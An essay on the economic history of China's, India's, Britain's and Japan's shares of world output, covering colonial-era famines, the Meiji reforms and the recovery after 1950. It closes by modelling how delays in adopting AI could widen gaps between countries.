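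Roy disputes even the early wage figures. Some may be payments to whole families or for finished jobs, so comparing them with later daily wages could show a decline that never happened. The early figures also come almost entirely from the northern plains, with none from the Deccan.

Roy thinks geography started the famines, since the Deccan was dry and had no snow-fed rivers. His best argument is that famines in the drylands stopped after 1900, although droughts continued and the rulers were the same. He credits railways, canals, cholera control and the famine codes, which set out how officials should organize relief. India's death rate fell to 25 per 1,000 by the 1940s.

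Sullivan and Hickel point out in their reply, *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, that over 1.2 million people also died in the north in 1877. The northern death rate rose from 41 per 1,000 in the 1890s to 48 in the next decade, after the supposed turning point. The government made people do hard labour for rations too small to live on, and kept collecting taxes while merchants exported grain. Mughal emperors, by contrast, banned exports and gave grain away.

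The comparison with the Mughals is weak. It relies on a British report of 1880 that cites court chronicles, and Roy notes that kings paid chroniclers to praise them. He cites a study by the economist Martin Ravallion, which found that exports fell after bad harvests. But a government intent on saving lives could have stopped exports altogether.

In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), Roy argues that nobody can test what officials felt, and that historians should ask what the state was able to do. The state had little money and poor information, and upper castes kept many poor people away from safe water. But what a state can do depends partly on its priorities. In the 1850s, India's government spent far more on its army than on public works, and a government that answered to Deccan villagers would probably have dug wells and stored grain sooner. The success of relief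 after 1900 suggests that many of the earlier deaths were avoidable.

Roy accepts that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed up to three million people, was different. He blames wartime food procurement and Bengal's elected ministers, who never declared a famine. But Britain controlled the army and the central government, so it was responsible for the procurement.

The evidence indicates that labourers in China and India were poor before the two countries lost share, and that their wages changed little in the century that followed. But the risk of dying in a bad year clearly rose, from the 1840s in China and the 1890s in India.

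### Britain's loss of share

Britain later lost share of world output almost exactly as fast as India had. By Maddison's figures, Britain's share fell from 9.0 percent in 1870 to 2.8 percent in 2008. Its economy grew by 1.9 percent a year while the world's grew by 2.8 percent, a gap that halves a country's share in 83 years. Between 1820 and 1913, India's share fell at a rate that would halve it in 84 years.

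Bolt and van Zanden estimate that British output per person rose sixfold between 1870 and 2010, from $5,829 to $11,061 in 1950 and $34,754 in 2010, in 2011 prices. At that average rate, output per person doubles every 54 years. Doubling would have taken about 280 years at the rate India grew between 1820 and 1913.

Britain also lost share for a different reason than India and China had. About six sevenths of Britain's loss came from faster population growth elsewhere, which does not make people in Britain poorer. India and China had lost share mainly because output per person rose faster elsewhere.

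Britain lost some power through its decline. In 1956 the United States used financial pressure to force it to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal. But no foreign state took over Britain's taxes or courts. Britain was fortunate that the United States, which overtook it, became its ally, and it might have fared much worse if Germany had won either world war.

Self-government alone would not have prevented famine. China had its own government during the famines of the 1870s, and it was fully independent when tens of millions of its people died in another famine in 1958–61. Being part of an economy that is gaining share does not guarantee safety either. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, when Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, whose share of world output was growing. The Irish elected only a minority of the Parliament that decided how much relief to send.

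Losing share did Britons little harm because their incomes kept growing and they could vote for protection against bad years. Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908, unemployment insurance in 1911 and a national health service in 1948, while its share of world output was falling. Most Indians and Chinese had neither rising incomes nor a government they could vote out, so they could still die when a harvest failed.

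## How Japan avoided subordination with a small share

Japan produced about 3.0 percent of world output in 1820, 2.3 percent in 1870 and 2.6 percent in 1913. China and India each had a larger share at all three dates. Between 1870 and 1913 the Japanese economy outgrew the world's by 0.3 percentage points a year, a rate at which its share would take about 220 years to double. Yet by 1911 Japan had defeated China and Russia and recovered control of its courts and tariffs.

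Japan had lost that control in much the same way as China. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed American warships into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports or risk war. The shogun, Japan's hereditary military ruler, gave in. Treaties with the Western powers then took away Japan's right to set its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

### What the new government did

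Japan had no national army or treasury in 1853. According to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018), the shogun ruled only 15 percent of the country directly. About 260 lords ran the rest as domains, each with its own soldiers, taxes and laws. Four of the larger domains overthrew the shogun in 1868 and governed in the name of the young emperor Meiji. In 1871 the new government abolished all the domains, including those four, and replaced them with prefectures under central control.

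A new land tax followed in 1873. The old tax took part of each year's rice harvest, while the new one took 3 percent of the land's assessed value, so revenue no longer fell when the harvest failed. By 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per person as China (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein 2025, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*). China had about ten times as many people, so Japan's total revenue was about four fifths of China's, though its economy was less than a fifth of the size. Some of this advantage predated the new tax, since the Meiji government inherited a stable land tax revenue from the shogunate (Nakabayashi 2008, *Rise of the Japanese fiscal state*).

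Conscription began in the same year and ended the monopoly on arms held by the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Many Japanese hated these changes. In 1873–74 peasants revolted against the land tax, conscription and compulsory schooling. In some prefectures they believed officials were draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners through the new telegraph lines. The government crushed these revolts brutally, and in 1877 its conscripts defeated a large samurai rebellion in the south-west.

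The government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who worked in Japan for four years on average. They spent more than half of their time teaching or working for the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other networks. Their pay was about 2 percent of government spending in 1876. A young Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer, ran the new engineering college in Tokyo, where students learned from British manuals in English and spent long periods working in mines and companies.

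The government built model factories to show private investors how foreign machinery worked. The best known was a silk mill at Tomioka, which opened in 1872 with French equipment and instructors. Most of these factories lost money, and the government sold many of them in the 1880s. The first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, also opened in 1872. By 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of track, while China, with a far larger territory, had a few hundred.

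Elementary school became compulsory in 1872, but attendance rose slowly at first. In 1874, 40 percent of boys and 15 percent of girls went to school. Five years later, the figures were 58 and 23 percent.

Private companies had more success with cotton than the government did. The state had promoted mills of 2,000 spindles, which were too small to be profitable. In 1883 investors in Osaka opened a steam-powered mill with 10,500 spindles and soon ran it day and night. A machine that runs 22 hours a day instead of 11 makes about twice as much yarn, so the interest and depreciation on each bale fall by nearly half. Low wages made the night shift cheap. Japanese mills also switched early to ring frames, which young women could learn to tend quickly, while the older spinning mules needed skilled men. Many of the women were teenagers from poor farm families, and tuberculosis spread in their dormitories.

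By 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported, although the treaties still held its tariffs to about 5 percent. Juhász and colleagues cite Clark's figures for 1910, in which output per unit of capital was 96 to 98 percent of the British level in Japanese mills and 66 to 79 percent in Chinese mills.

### Technical books in Japanese

By 1883 Japan had been open to trade for 25 years, and most of the big Meiji reforms were nearly a decade old, but four fifths of its exports were still primary products such as raw materials. Manufactures' share of exports then tripled in 13 years. Juhász and colleagues think this happened because Japanese entrepreneurs could finally read about modern production in their own language.

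In a count of technical books in 33 languages, based on library catalogues, 84 percent of the books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. The main Japanese library held 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 by 1890, more than in any other language except English and French.

Translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for most of the new machinery. Plans for Japan's first mechanized cotton mill, which opened in 1867, began when a lord showed his adviser an English book on spinning. The adviser knew Dutch but not English, and translating the book into Dutch took a year. After Perry's arrival, the shogunate set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile an English–Japanese dictionary. Translators built new terms from familiar Chinese characters, so that "telegraph" became "electric message".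 Publishers had little reason to pay for translations because rivals could paraphrase them. At least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn from British inventions. They compared the words in 460 English technical manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852:

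relevance = (p · m) / (|p| × |m|)

where p lists how often each word appears in the patents and m how often it appears in an industry's manuals, with extra weight on words that few texts use. The score is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the texts share no words. Suppose there were only two words, and the patents used "spindle" 12 times and "furnace" 5 times. A spinning manual that used only "spindle" would score 12/13, or 0.92, and a charcoal manual that used only "furnace" would score 5/13, or 0.38. With the full vocabulary, scores run from 0.007 for lead to 0.146 for textile yarn.

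They then compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In Japan, if an industry's score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster. Its productivity, which they inferred from trade flows, grew 1.2 points a year faster. The difference in exports compounds to more than tenfold over 25 years, though many industries started from almost nothing. But relevance explains only 11 percent of the variation in export growth among Japan's 71 industries.

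In countries that used none of the four leading technical languages, a higher score was associated with export growth that was 7 points a year slower. In countries that used one of those languages, the effect was 7.8 points higher, making it positive but less than one point. Juhász and colleagues say these countries resembled Japan, but the resemblance is weak. They attribute the difference to Japan's late start, which left it with more to learn from British patents.

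Within Japan, industries with high scores grew more slowly than others between 1875 and 1880, and grew clearly faster only over the longer period to 1895. This is good evidence against explanations that rely on a permanent feature of Japanese culture or geography. It is weaker evidence that books, rather than other reforms, caused the growth, because those reforms also took time to work. Children who entered the new schools in 1872 reached working age in the 1880s, as did the first graduates of Dyer's college.

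It is also unclear how many people could read the manuals. Juhász and colleagues infer that most young men could by the 1880s, partly from army tests in 1909, when over 90 percent of conscripts in nearly every prefecture could write a formal letter. But those conscripts had gone to school in the 1890s. Still, a mill needs only a few people who can read an engineering manual, and Japanese mills that employed a college-trained engineer in the 1890s were more productive than those that did not.

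### Japan's head start

Japan was already richer per person than China and India in 1868. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) estimates that Japan's output per person grew from $675 in 1721 to $1,011 in 1874, while China's and India's fell. By the early 1870s the average Japanese produced about 60 percent more than the average Chinese and nearly twice as much as the average Indian.

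Growth of 0.26 percent a year, which doubles income in about 270 years, was too slow to keep up with Britain. Over those 153 years, Japanese output per person fell from 42 to 24 percent of the British level. Without the Meiji reforms, Japan would probably have kept falling behind.

Some of the growth is also uncertain. Bassino and colleagues have harvest records for farming, but they inferred the output of industry and services from town populations and population density, using relationships observed between 1874 and 1909. Juhász and colleagues cite the economic historian Yuzuru Kumon, who objects that there is no direct evidence of growth in those sectors. Even if output per person in industry and services had not grown, the figures for farming, forestry and fishing would give growth of about 0.15 percent a year, so Japan would still have done better than China and India.

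Bassino and colleagues put Japanese income in 1874 about a third higher than Maddison did. Their figure raises the estimate of Japan's share of world output in the early 1870s from 2.3 percent to nearly 3 percent.

Markets and literacy helped too. Koyama (2020), reviewing Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, reports that many Japanese villagers already made goods for sale and used money. Japan's literacy and life expectancy compared well with those of all but the most advanced parts of north-western Europe, though its wages were very low. Vries argues that these advantages would not have produced sustained growth if the old system of domains had survived. Japan had been commercial for well over a century before its growth sped up, which supports his argument.

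### Arsenals without taxes in China

China began reforms in 1861, seven years before Japan's change of government. Officials called the effort self-strengthening. They built arsenals, shipyards and ironworks, opened military academies and language schools, and translated Western scientific works. They later added a steamship company, telegraph lines and cotton mills. By the 1890s China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships, larger than any ship in the Japanese navy.

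The reformers did not get a tax system that could support all this. Until the 1850s Beijing controlled how the provinces spent their taxes. During the Taiping war it let provincial officials raise armies and tax goods in transit. Liu's *Changes in China's fiscal system in the Late Qing* describes how the central government had to hand over fundraising, tax collection and spending until it shared control of finance with the provinces. Large projects such as the Fuzhou shipyard then depended on whatever local money their managers could find. But the provinces still needed the court's approval to set up new administrative bodies, so they could not easily carry out wider reforms themselves.

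China could not have afforded Japan's school system. Japan spent 11 percent of its budget on education in 1880. China had an eighth of Japan's revenue per person, so it would have had to spend almost 90 percent of its budget to match Japan's education spending per person.

Koyama and colleagues attribute the two countries' different responses partly to size. In their model, a country is a line that enemies can attack from either end, and a government's strength fades with distance from its base. Suppose each end needs a strength of 10, strength falls by 1 for every unit of distance, and a base costs the square of its strength. If the line is 4 units long, a single base in the middle needs a strength of 12 and costs 144, while two bases, one at each end, cost 100 each, or 200 in all, so one central government is cheaper. If the line is 20 units long, the central base needs a strength of 20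 and costs 400, so two regional governments are cheaper, still costing 200 in all.

On this view, Western navies gave Japan a reason to unite, while China had a reason to divide its defence because Russia was pressing on its land frontier and Western fleets on its coast. This helps explain why Beijing gave up power to the provinces. It doesn't explain why the provinces failed to modernize on their own, even though several had about as many people as Japan. The court's fear of losing control seems a better explanation. When the court finally allowed provincial assemblies in the 1900s, they helped bring down the dynasty.

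Leaders who wanted reform did not always achieve it. Koyama notes that Li Hongzhang, who led many of the self-strengthening projects, also wanted to develop China, and that reform depended on the power to overcome people who benefited from the existing order. Koyama criticizes Vries for not explaining which political coalition gave Japan's leaders that power. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in the economic history blog post *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, adds that rulers in Egypt, Iran and the Ottoman Empire also set out to modernize. Egypt and the Ottomans borrowed heavily abroad, and after they defaulted in the 1870s their European creditors gained control of much of their revenue. Japan, by contrast, paid for most of its early reforms from taxes.

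### Two wars and the end of the treaties

In 1894 Japan and China went to war over influence in Korea. China's economy was four to five times as large as Japan's, and even on an index that multiplies GDP by GDP per person, China led by about two to one. But Japan's ships were faster and had more quick-firing guns, and most of China's regional fleets stayed out of the war. Japan destroyed the northern fleet and captured its bases. Under the 1895 peace treaty, Japan took Taiwan and received a large indemnity, and it spent most of that money on its army and navy.

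Japan was still vulnerable to the great powers after its victory. China had also given up the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria, but within days Russia, Germany and France made Japan return it. Russia then leased part of it for a naval base at Port Arthur.

In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. British yards had built all of Japan's battleships, and loans from London and New York covered about two fifths of the cost of the war. Russia's economy was about three times as large as Japan's, but its troops and supplies had to cross Siberia on a mostly single-track railway. Its Baltic fleet took seven months to reach East Asia, and the Japanese navy destroyed it in the Tsushima strait in May 1905. By then Japan had nearly exhausted its money and trained officers, and a revolution had broken out in Russia. Japan won a limited war near its own bases but probably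 could not have won a much longer one.

Japan recovered its legal rights only partly through these victories. Western governments had refused to put their citizens under Japanese courts until Japan had laws they recognized. Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and drew up new legal codes on French and German models. Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in a treaty of July 1894, shortly before the war with China began, and foreigners came under Japanese law in 1899. Japan built its cotton industry without full control of its tariffs, which it regained only in 1911.

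### What other countries could have copied

Japan's case suggests that a country behind the leaders needed a capable government with enough revenue to avoid subordination, but did not need a large share of world output. China collected slightly more tax than Japan, so total revenue can't be the right measure of "enough". China had to govern ten times as many people before it could spend anything on a navy, while Japan had more left over and one government deciding how to spend it. It is impossible to tell from one success exactly where the threshold lay.

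Japan also had advantages that other countries could not choose. In the 1850s and 1860s Britain and France were busy with China and India, which offered larger markets, and the United States was fighting a civil war. Distance made Japan expensive to attack. When Britain wanted to contain Russia, it found Japan a useful ally. Their 1902 alliance discouraged France from joining Russia's war against Japan.

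The technology was also unusually easy to copy. British patents from before 1852 were still useful to Japanese industry after 1880, and foreign firms sold the machines with instructions for running them. A country 30 years behind could catch up in cotton spinning because the basic methods had changed little in that time. Japan was still far from rich in 1913, and most of its catch-up growth came after 1950.

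Japan also gained its security partly by dominating its neighbours. In 1876 it forced Korea to sign a treaty that exempted Japanese residents from Korean courts, much as Western powers had done to Japan. In 1895 it made Taiwan a colony, and China had to pay the indemnity that helped finance Japan's later rearmament. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. Other countries could have copied Japan's schools and taxes without harming anyone, but to copy its conquests, each would have needed a weaker country to subordinate.

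## How China and India regained share after 1950

In Maddison's figures, China and India together produced under 9 percent of world output in 1950 and about 24 percent in 2008. Nearly all of the gain came after 1973. (India here means the present republic, without Pakistan and Bangladesh.)

| Percent of world output | 1950 | 1973 | 1989 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
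| India | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Japan | 3.0 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| United States | 27.3 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 18.6 |

Between 1950 and 1973 China's output grew by 4.8 percent a year, far faster than in any earlier period since 1820. But world output also grew by 4.8 percent a year, so China's share of world output did not change. India's output grew by 3.5 percent a year, more than three times as fast as in its best colonial decades, but its share fell by a quarter.

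The world then slowed down while China and India sped up. From 1973 to 1989, China outgrew the world by 3.2 percentage points a year and India by 1.5. From 1989 to 2008, China grew by 7.7 percent a year and the world by 3.4, a gap of 4.3 points, enough to double China's share in 16 years. Against the rest of the world, China's gap was 4.9 points. India outgrew the world by 2.8 points a year, enough to double its share in 25 years.

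China's share of world output fell from 17.1 percent in 1870 to 8.8 percent in 1913, an average decline of about 1.5 percent a year. It later rose from 7.7 percent to 17.5 percent in 19 years, almost three times as fast. The leaders of the nineteenth century could pull ahead only as fast as they invented and installed new methods. A country far behind them can adopt decades of existing inventions at once, and economists call the resulting growth catch-up growth.

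China's gain came entirely from output per person, since its share of world population fell slightly. Its output per person rose from 21 percent of the world average in 1950 to nearly 90 percent in 2008.

### Shares in 2026

Maddison's figures end in 2008, and the later ones come from the International Monetary Fund. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China's share of world output in 2025 at 19.6 percent in international dollars, India's at 8.2 percent and the American share at 14.6 percent. The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026) reproduces growth forecasts for 2026 of 4.5 percent for China, 7.0 percent for India and 2.3 percent for the United States. With world growth of 3.1 percent, those rates give the 2026 shares in the table.

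The shares at market exchange rates use the IMF's October GDP forecasts. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives $21.55 trillion for China and $32.64 trillion for the United States. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), gives $4.06 trillion for India.

| Percent of world total | Population, 2025 | Output in international dollars, 2026 | Output at market rates, 2026 |
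|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.5 | 19.9 | 17 |
| India | 18.2 | 8.5 | 3 |
| United States | 4.3 | 14.5 | 25 |

Market exchange rates overstate high-income economies' share of world output by nearly 16 percentage points, according to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a worldwide comparison of prices. In international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries, India's output is worth more than four times as much as at market rates, and China's about twice as much. Our World in Data's *Data update* shows that China's economy overtook the American one in international dollars around the mid-2010s. At market rates, the American economy is still one and a half times as large as China's.

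Market exchange rates are useful for measuring what a country can buy abroad, but they also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to production. In April 2026 India fell to sixth place in the IMF's ranking of economies at market rates, behind Japan and Britain. India's economy had not shrunk, as a former deputy governor of its central bank points out in *The Mirage of Market Exchange Rates* (Patra, 2026).

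The IMF's shares do not form a continuous series with Maddison's. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), from a council that advises India's prime minister, puts China at 4 percent of world output in 1992, while Maddison puts it at 7.7 percent in 1989. The newer data use later price surveys and China's official growth rates. Those rates are higher than the ones Maddison and Bolt and van Zanden use, so they imply that China started out poorer. Comparing Maddison's 17.5 percent for 2008 with the IMF's 19.6 percent for 2025 therefore understates China's gain. Both sources show a very fast recovery, and in the newer data China's share grew nearly fivefold between 1992 and 2025, or by 4.8 percent a year.

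Maddison estimated that China produced a third of world output in 1820. China has not regained that share, and its share is now growing more slowly. At the growth rates forecast for 2026, China's share would take about 50 years to double and India's about 19. In 2025, China's output per person was 12 percent above the world average but only a third of the American level. India's was 45 percent of the world average.

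### Japan and South Korea went first

Japan's output grew by 8.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, 4.1 percentage points faster than the world's. China later outgrew the world by almost the same margin. Japanese companies licensed American and European technology, improved it and sold the products abroad, especially in the United States.

South Korea started from a lower level and became more than twenty times richer per person between 1950 and 2008. Its government gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets. It mostly kept foreign companies from owning Korean industry, so Korean firms bought foreign knowledge piece by piece. Hyundai's first car of its own, the Pony of 1975, had a Japanese engine and an Italian design, and a British manager ran the project.

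These two cases gave Chinese leaders a nearby model. They also suggest that a country can catch up without first letting foreign companies build its factories.

### What changed in China and India

By 1950 both countries had governments that could set tariffs, direct credit and decide which foreigners to admit. Self-government did not bring a recovery by itself, since India's share kept falling for a quarter of a century. It was not strictly necessary either, as Hong Kong overtook Britain in income per person around 1990 while still a British colony. Sovereignty let governments choose a development policy, and for decades China and India chose badly. India protected its industries and required companies to get licences to expand. China collectivized its farms and then tried to industrialize very quickly, which led to the famine of 1958–61.

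Land reform worked when it let farmers keep what they grew. Before the Second World War, tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland, and many handed over about half their crop. Under the American occupation most of them became owners, and South Korea and Taiwan carried out similar reforms. China gave land to peasants in the early 1950s but soon took it back for collectives. In a team of 30 households that shares its harvest equally, a family that grows an extra sack of rice keeps a thirtieth of it. After 1978 families could farm their own plots and keep whatever they produced beyond a quota. Justin Yifu Lin's *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) attributed about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change.

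Schooling had prepared China's workforce before the reforms. About two thirds of Chinese adults could read in 1982, compared with about four in ten Indians in 1981. Higher literacy is one plausible reason China moved so many more people into factories than India did.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build some 150 large industrial projects, but imported equipment did little for efficiency under central planning. Xiaodong Zhu (2012), in *Understanding China's Growth*, attributes more than three quarters of the growth in Chinese output per person between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, which had fallen between 1952 and 1978. China also invested over 40 percent of its GDP in some years after 1978, and better methods kept that investment worthwhile. India went through a milder version of the same change. Its growth picked up around 1980, a decade before it cut tariffs and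 scrapped most licences in 1991, so those reforms can't have started it.

### Factories that came with their know-how

The trade economist Richard Baldwin offers the best-known explanation for the speed of the recovery after 1990. In *The Great Convergence* (2016), he distinguishes the cost of moving goods from the cost of moving ideas. Steamships and railways made goods cheap to move, so factories no longer had to be near their customers. But engineers and managers still had to work close together, so industry clustered in a few rich countries, and the knowledge gained there mostly stayed. Around 1990, cheap telecommunications and computing let companies coordinate production across several countries. They could then send single stages of production to low-wage countries, along with the methods for running them.

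Suppose an hour's work costs $20 in Upland and makes ten shirts, while in Lowland it costs $2 and makes one. The labour in each shirt costs $2 in both countries. If an Upland company takes its machines and methods to Lowland and gets eight shirts an hour there, the labour in each shirt costs 25 cents, which gives the company a strong reason to teach Lowlanders its methods.

Bombay's mill owners faced similar wage differences in 1910 and bought the same machines as Lancashire, yet their output per worker stayed low. A multinational company in 1995 could not only sell equipment but also check quality every day, replace a bad manager and sell the product under its own brand. China opened special zones for foreign investors from 1980 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By the mid-2000s, foreign-owned companies and joint ventures accounted for more than half of China's exports. China's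 share of world manufacturing rose from about 3 percent in 1990 to nearly a fifth in 2010.

At first much of the value in those exports came from other countries. Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert (2010), in *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit with the People's Republic of China*, found that Chinese assembly accounted for $6.50 of an iPhone's $179 manufacturing cost. Xing later estimated that the Chinese share had risen to about a quarter for the 2017 model because Chinese companies had learned to make more of the components.

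Labour stayed cheap for years because so many workers kept moving from farms to factories. About 70 percent of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, compared with about 40 percent in 2008. A worker who leaves a crowded farm for a factory raises national output even if neither the farm nor the factory becomes more productive.

Baldwin's account fits the 1990s and 2000s better than the years before. China's share had already risen by two thirds between 1973 and 1989, when farming and small rural industries led its growth and international calls were still expensive. The account fits India less well, since India's best-known export success was software. But it explains why the gains were concentrated. Companies moved their know-how only to places where they built or supplied factories, and most of those places were in a handful of countries.

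### Do poor countries catch up in general?

Growth in two countries can transform the distribution of world output, but it doesn't show that poverty helps a country grow. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) estimate in *GDP per capita since 1820* that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950. They find that global inequality began to fall only recently, because of growth in China and India.

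The usual test counts every country once, whatever its size, and fits the line

growth of income per person = a + b × ln(initial income per person)

If b is negative, poorer countries grow faster, which economists call unconditional convergence. They found none for most of the late twentieth century. Poor countries caught up only with countries that had similar schooling, investment and policies.

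Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian (2021) overturned that finding in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*. They found in several datasets that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s, mainly because growth in poor countries sped up rather than because growth in rich ones slowed. Middle-income countries had grown fastest of all since the mid-1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea of a "middle-income trap".

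Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, measured how growth varied with income across countries. Between 1985 and 1995, each one-unit increase in the natural log of income per person was associated with about 0.5 percentage points more annual growth, so richer countries were pulling away. Between 2005 and 2015, it was associated with about 0.7 points less. At that rate, a country with a ninth of another's income would at first grow about 1.5 points a year faster, and would take about a century to reach a third of the other's income. Policies and institutions in poor countries had meanwhile become more like those in rich ones, and differences in them predicted growth less well than before.

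Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina replied that the trend disappears once the test allows for lasting differences between countries. But such a test measures whether each country approaches its own normal level of income. A country can do that and remain poor, so the simpler test is the relevant one for studying lost share.

The period of general catch-up may already have ended. In January 2025 the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* reported that, since 2014, income per person in developing economies other than China and India had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich ones. Large economies account for most of world growth even when small poor ones grow faster, so Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) does not show that catch-up has ended. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF's Deniz Igan expects AI investment and changes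 in the prices of traded goods to widen the differences between economies.

### Why the loss was reversible

China and India could recover because they still had their people and land. A country with a fifth of the world's people needs only average output per person to produce a fifth of world output. If China matched American output per person and other countries' output stayed the same, it would produce over 40 percent of world output.

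The native peoples of North America lost far more than their share of world output. Maddison estimates that output on the territory of the United States fell from $800 million in 1500 to $527 million in 1700, as disease and war killed most of the population. The territory then gained share faster than any other in history, but settlers owned the land and received most of the income. By the time industrial technology could have made the native peoples rich, they were a small minority without a state of their own.

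China and India also needed knowledge from the leading economies, which shared much of it. Companies sold machines and licences, students came home with degrees, and the lag before a new technology reached poor countries had been shrinking since the nineteenth century. Some of this sharing was a political choice, and a leading country with different aims might have shared less. The United States opened its market to Japan and South Korea partly to strengthen them against communism, and it drew closer to China in the 1970s to counter the Soviet Union.

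Foreign companies had to employ Chinese people to use China's cheap labour. They paid wages and trained staff, some of whom later started rival firms. Wages rose as the supply of rural workers tightened. Owners of capital needed the labour of hundreds of millions of people, but they may not need it with advanced AI.

China's share began to recover only in the 1970s, about 150 years after its peak and about 130 years after the First Opium War. Several generations lived and died in between without benefiting from the later growth.

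Most poor regions outside Asia have not recovered in the same way. Latin America had about 8 percent of world output in both 1950 and 2008. Africa's share fell from 3.8 to 3.4 percent, although its share of world population rose from about 9 percent to nearly 15 percent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has a large population, fertile land and some of the world's richest mineral deposits, but its people are poorer on average than they were at independence in 1960.

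## The same arithmetic at growth of tens of percent a year

China's output relative to the rest of the world's took 130 years to fall tenfold, because the growth gap was only 1.8 percentage points a year. If a country grows more slowly than everyone else by a constant gap d, its output relative to theirs falls by a factor F in

t = ln F / d

years. For China, F was 10.2, and the natural logarithm of 10.2 is 2.32. Dividing 2.32 by 0.0179, the actual gap, gives 130 years. Wider gaps give much shorter times.

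| Gap with the rest of the world, points a year | Time for relative output to halve | Time for China's tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 39 years | 130 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 23 years |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 2.3 years |

These gaps are between continuously compounded rates, which differ noticeably from ordinary annual rates when growth is this fast. Output that rises by 30 percent in a year has a continuous rate of 26 percent (ln 1.3), and output that doubles every year has a rate of 69 percent. A country that did not grow would take 9 years to lose as much ground as China did if the rest of the world grew at the first rate, and a little over 3 years at the second.

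A country growing 30 percent a year outpaces a slower one by 30 percentage points only if the slower one does not grow at all.

### Three ways for growth to speed up

If AI adds the same number of percentage points to every country's growth rate, the gaps between those rates stay the same and no country loses share any faster.

If AI instead multiplies growth rates by ten, Upland might go from 3 percent a year to 30 and Lowland from 1 percent to 10. The gap between them would widen from 2 points to 20, so Lowland's output relative to Upland's would halve every 3.5 years instead of every 35. Similarly, if the rest of the world had grown at 30 percent a year instead of 1.84, and China's growth had risen in proportion, China's 130 years of decline would have taken 8.

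Lowland might also get everything Upland has, but a fixed number of years later. If the two are otherwise alike, the ratio of their outputs is

ratio = (1 + g)^D

where g is Upland's annual growth rate and D is the delay in years. With a five-year delay and 2 percent growth, Upland is 10 percent ahead. At 30 percent growth it is 3.7 times as rich. The ratio widens during the five years when Upland is already growing at 30 percent and Lowland still at 2. Then Lowland speeds up too and the ratio stays at 3.7. If Upland later slows to 2 percent, Lowland has five fast years left and the ratio shrinks back to where it began. But if growth keeps accelerating, so does the widening.

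A long enough delay in adopting AI can cause as large a relative loss as China suffered. If a country grows at 2 percent until AI arrives, it falls behind tenfold after a delay of 31 years if the leader grows at 10 percent, 10 years at 30 percent, and 3.5 years if the leader's output doubles annually. Israel's 11-month lag behind American AI models would reduce its relative output by a factor of only about 1.3 if the leader grew at 30 percent. But the loss depends on how long a country takes to put AI to work across its economy, which is usually far longer than it takes to get a good model.

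### A ten-year delay in poorer countries

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by a philanthropic funder, works out what a fixed delay would mean for 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Its model treats the economy as a set of tasks that either machines or people do:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

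where Y is output, K capital, L labour and f the fraction of tasks that machines do. As f rises, the limited supply of workers holds output back less. In the leading economies f climbs an S-shaped curve to full automation over 15 years, and growth reaches 18 percent a year. Poorer countries climb the same curve ten years later.

The 15-year figure is a compromise. According to the footnoted version of the post on the blog ChatGDP, the transition would take about 5 years if the whole economy moved as fast as software does, and 30 if it moved at the pace of older technologies.

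The delay has several causes. Poorer countries do more farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work. They pay higher interest on machines and have less reliable electricity. Their low wages also make automation less profitable, as Allen argued about spinning machines. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country must wait 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years.

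After 25 years, average income in these countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. At a 4 percent discount rate, the lost income has a present value of $1.2 quadrillion, about 11 times what the world now produces in a year. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion.

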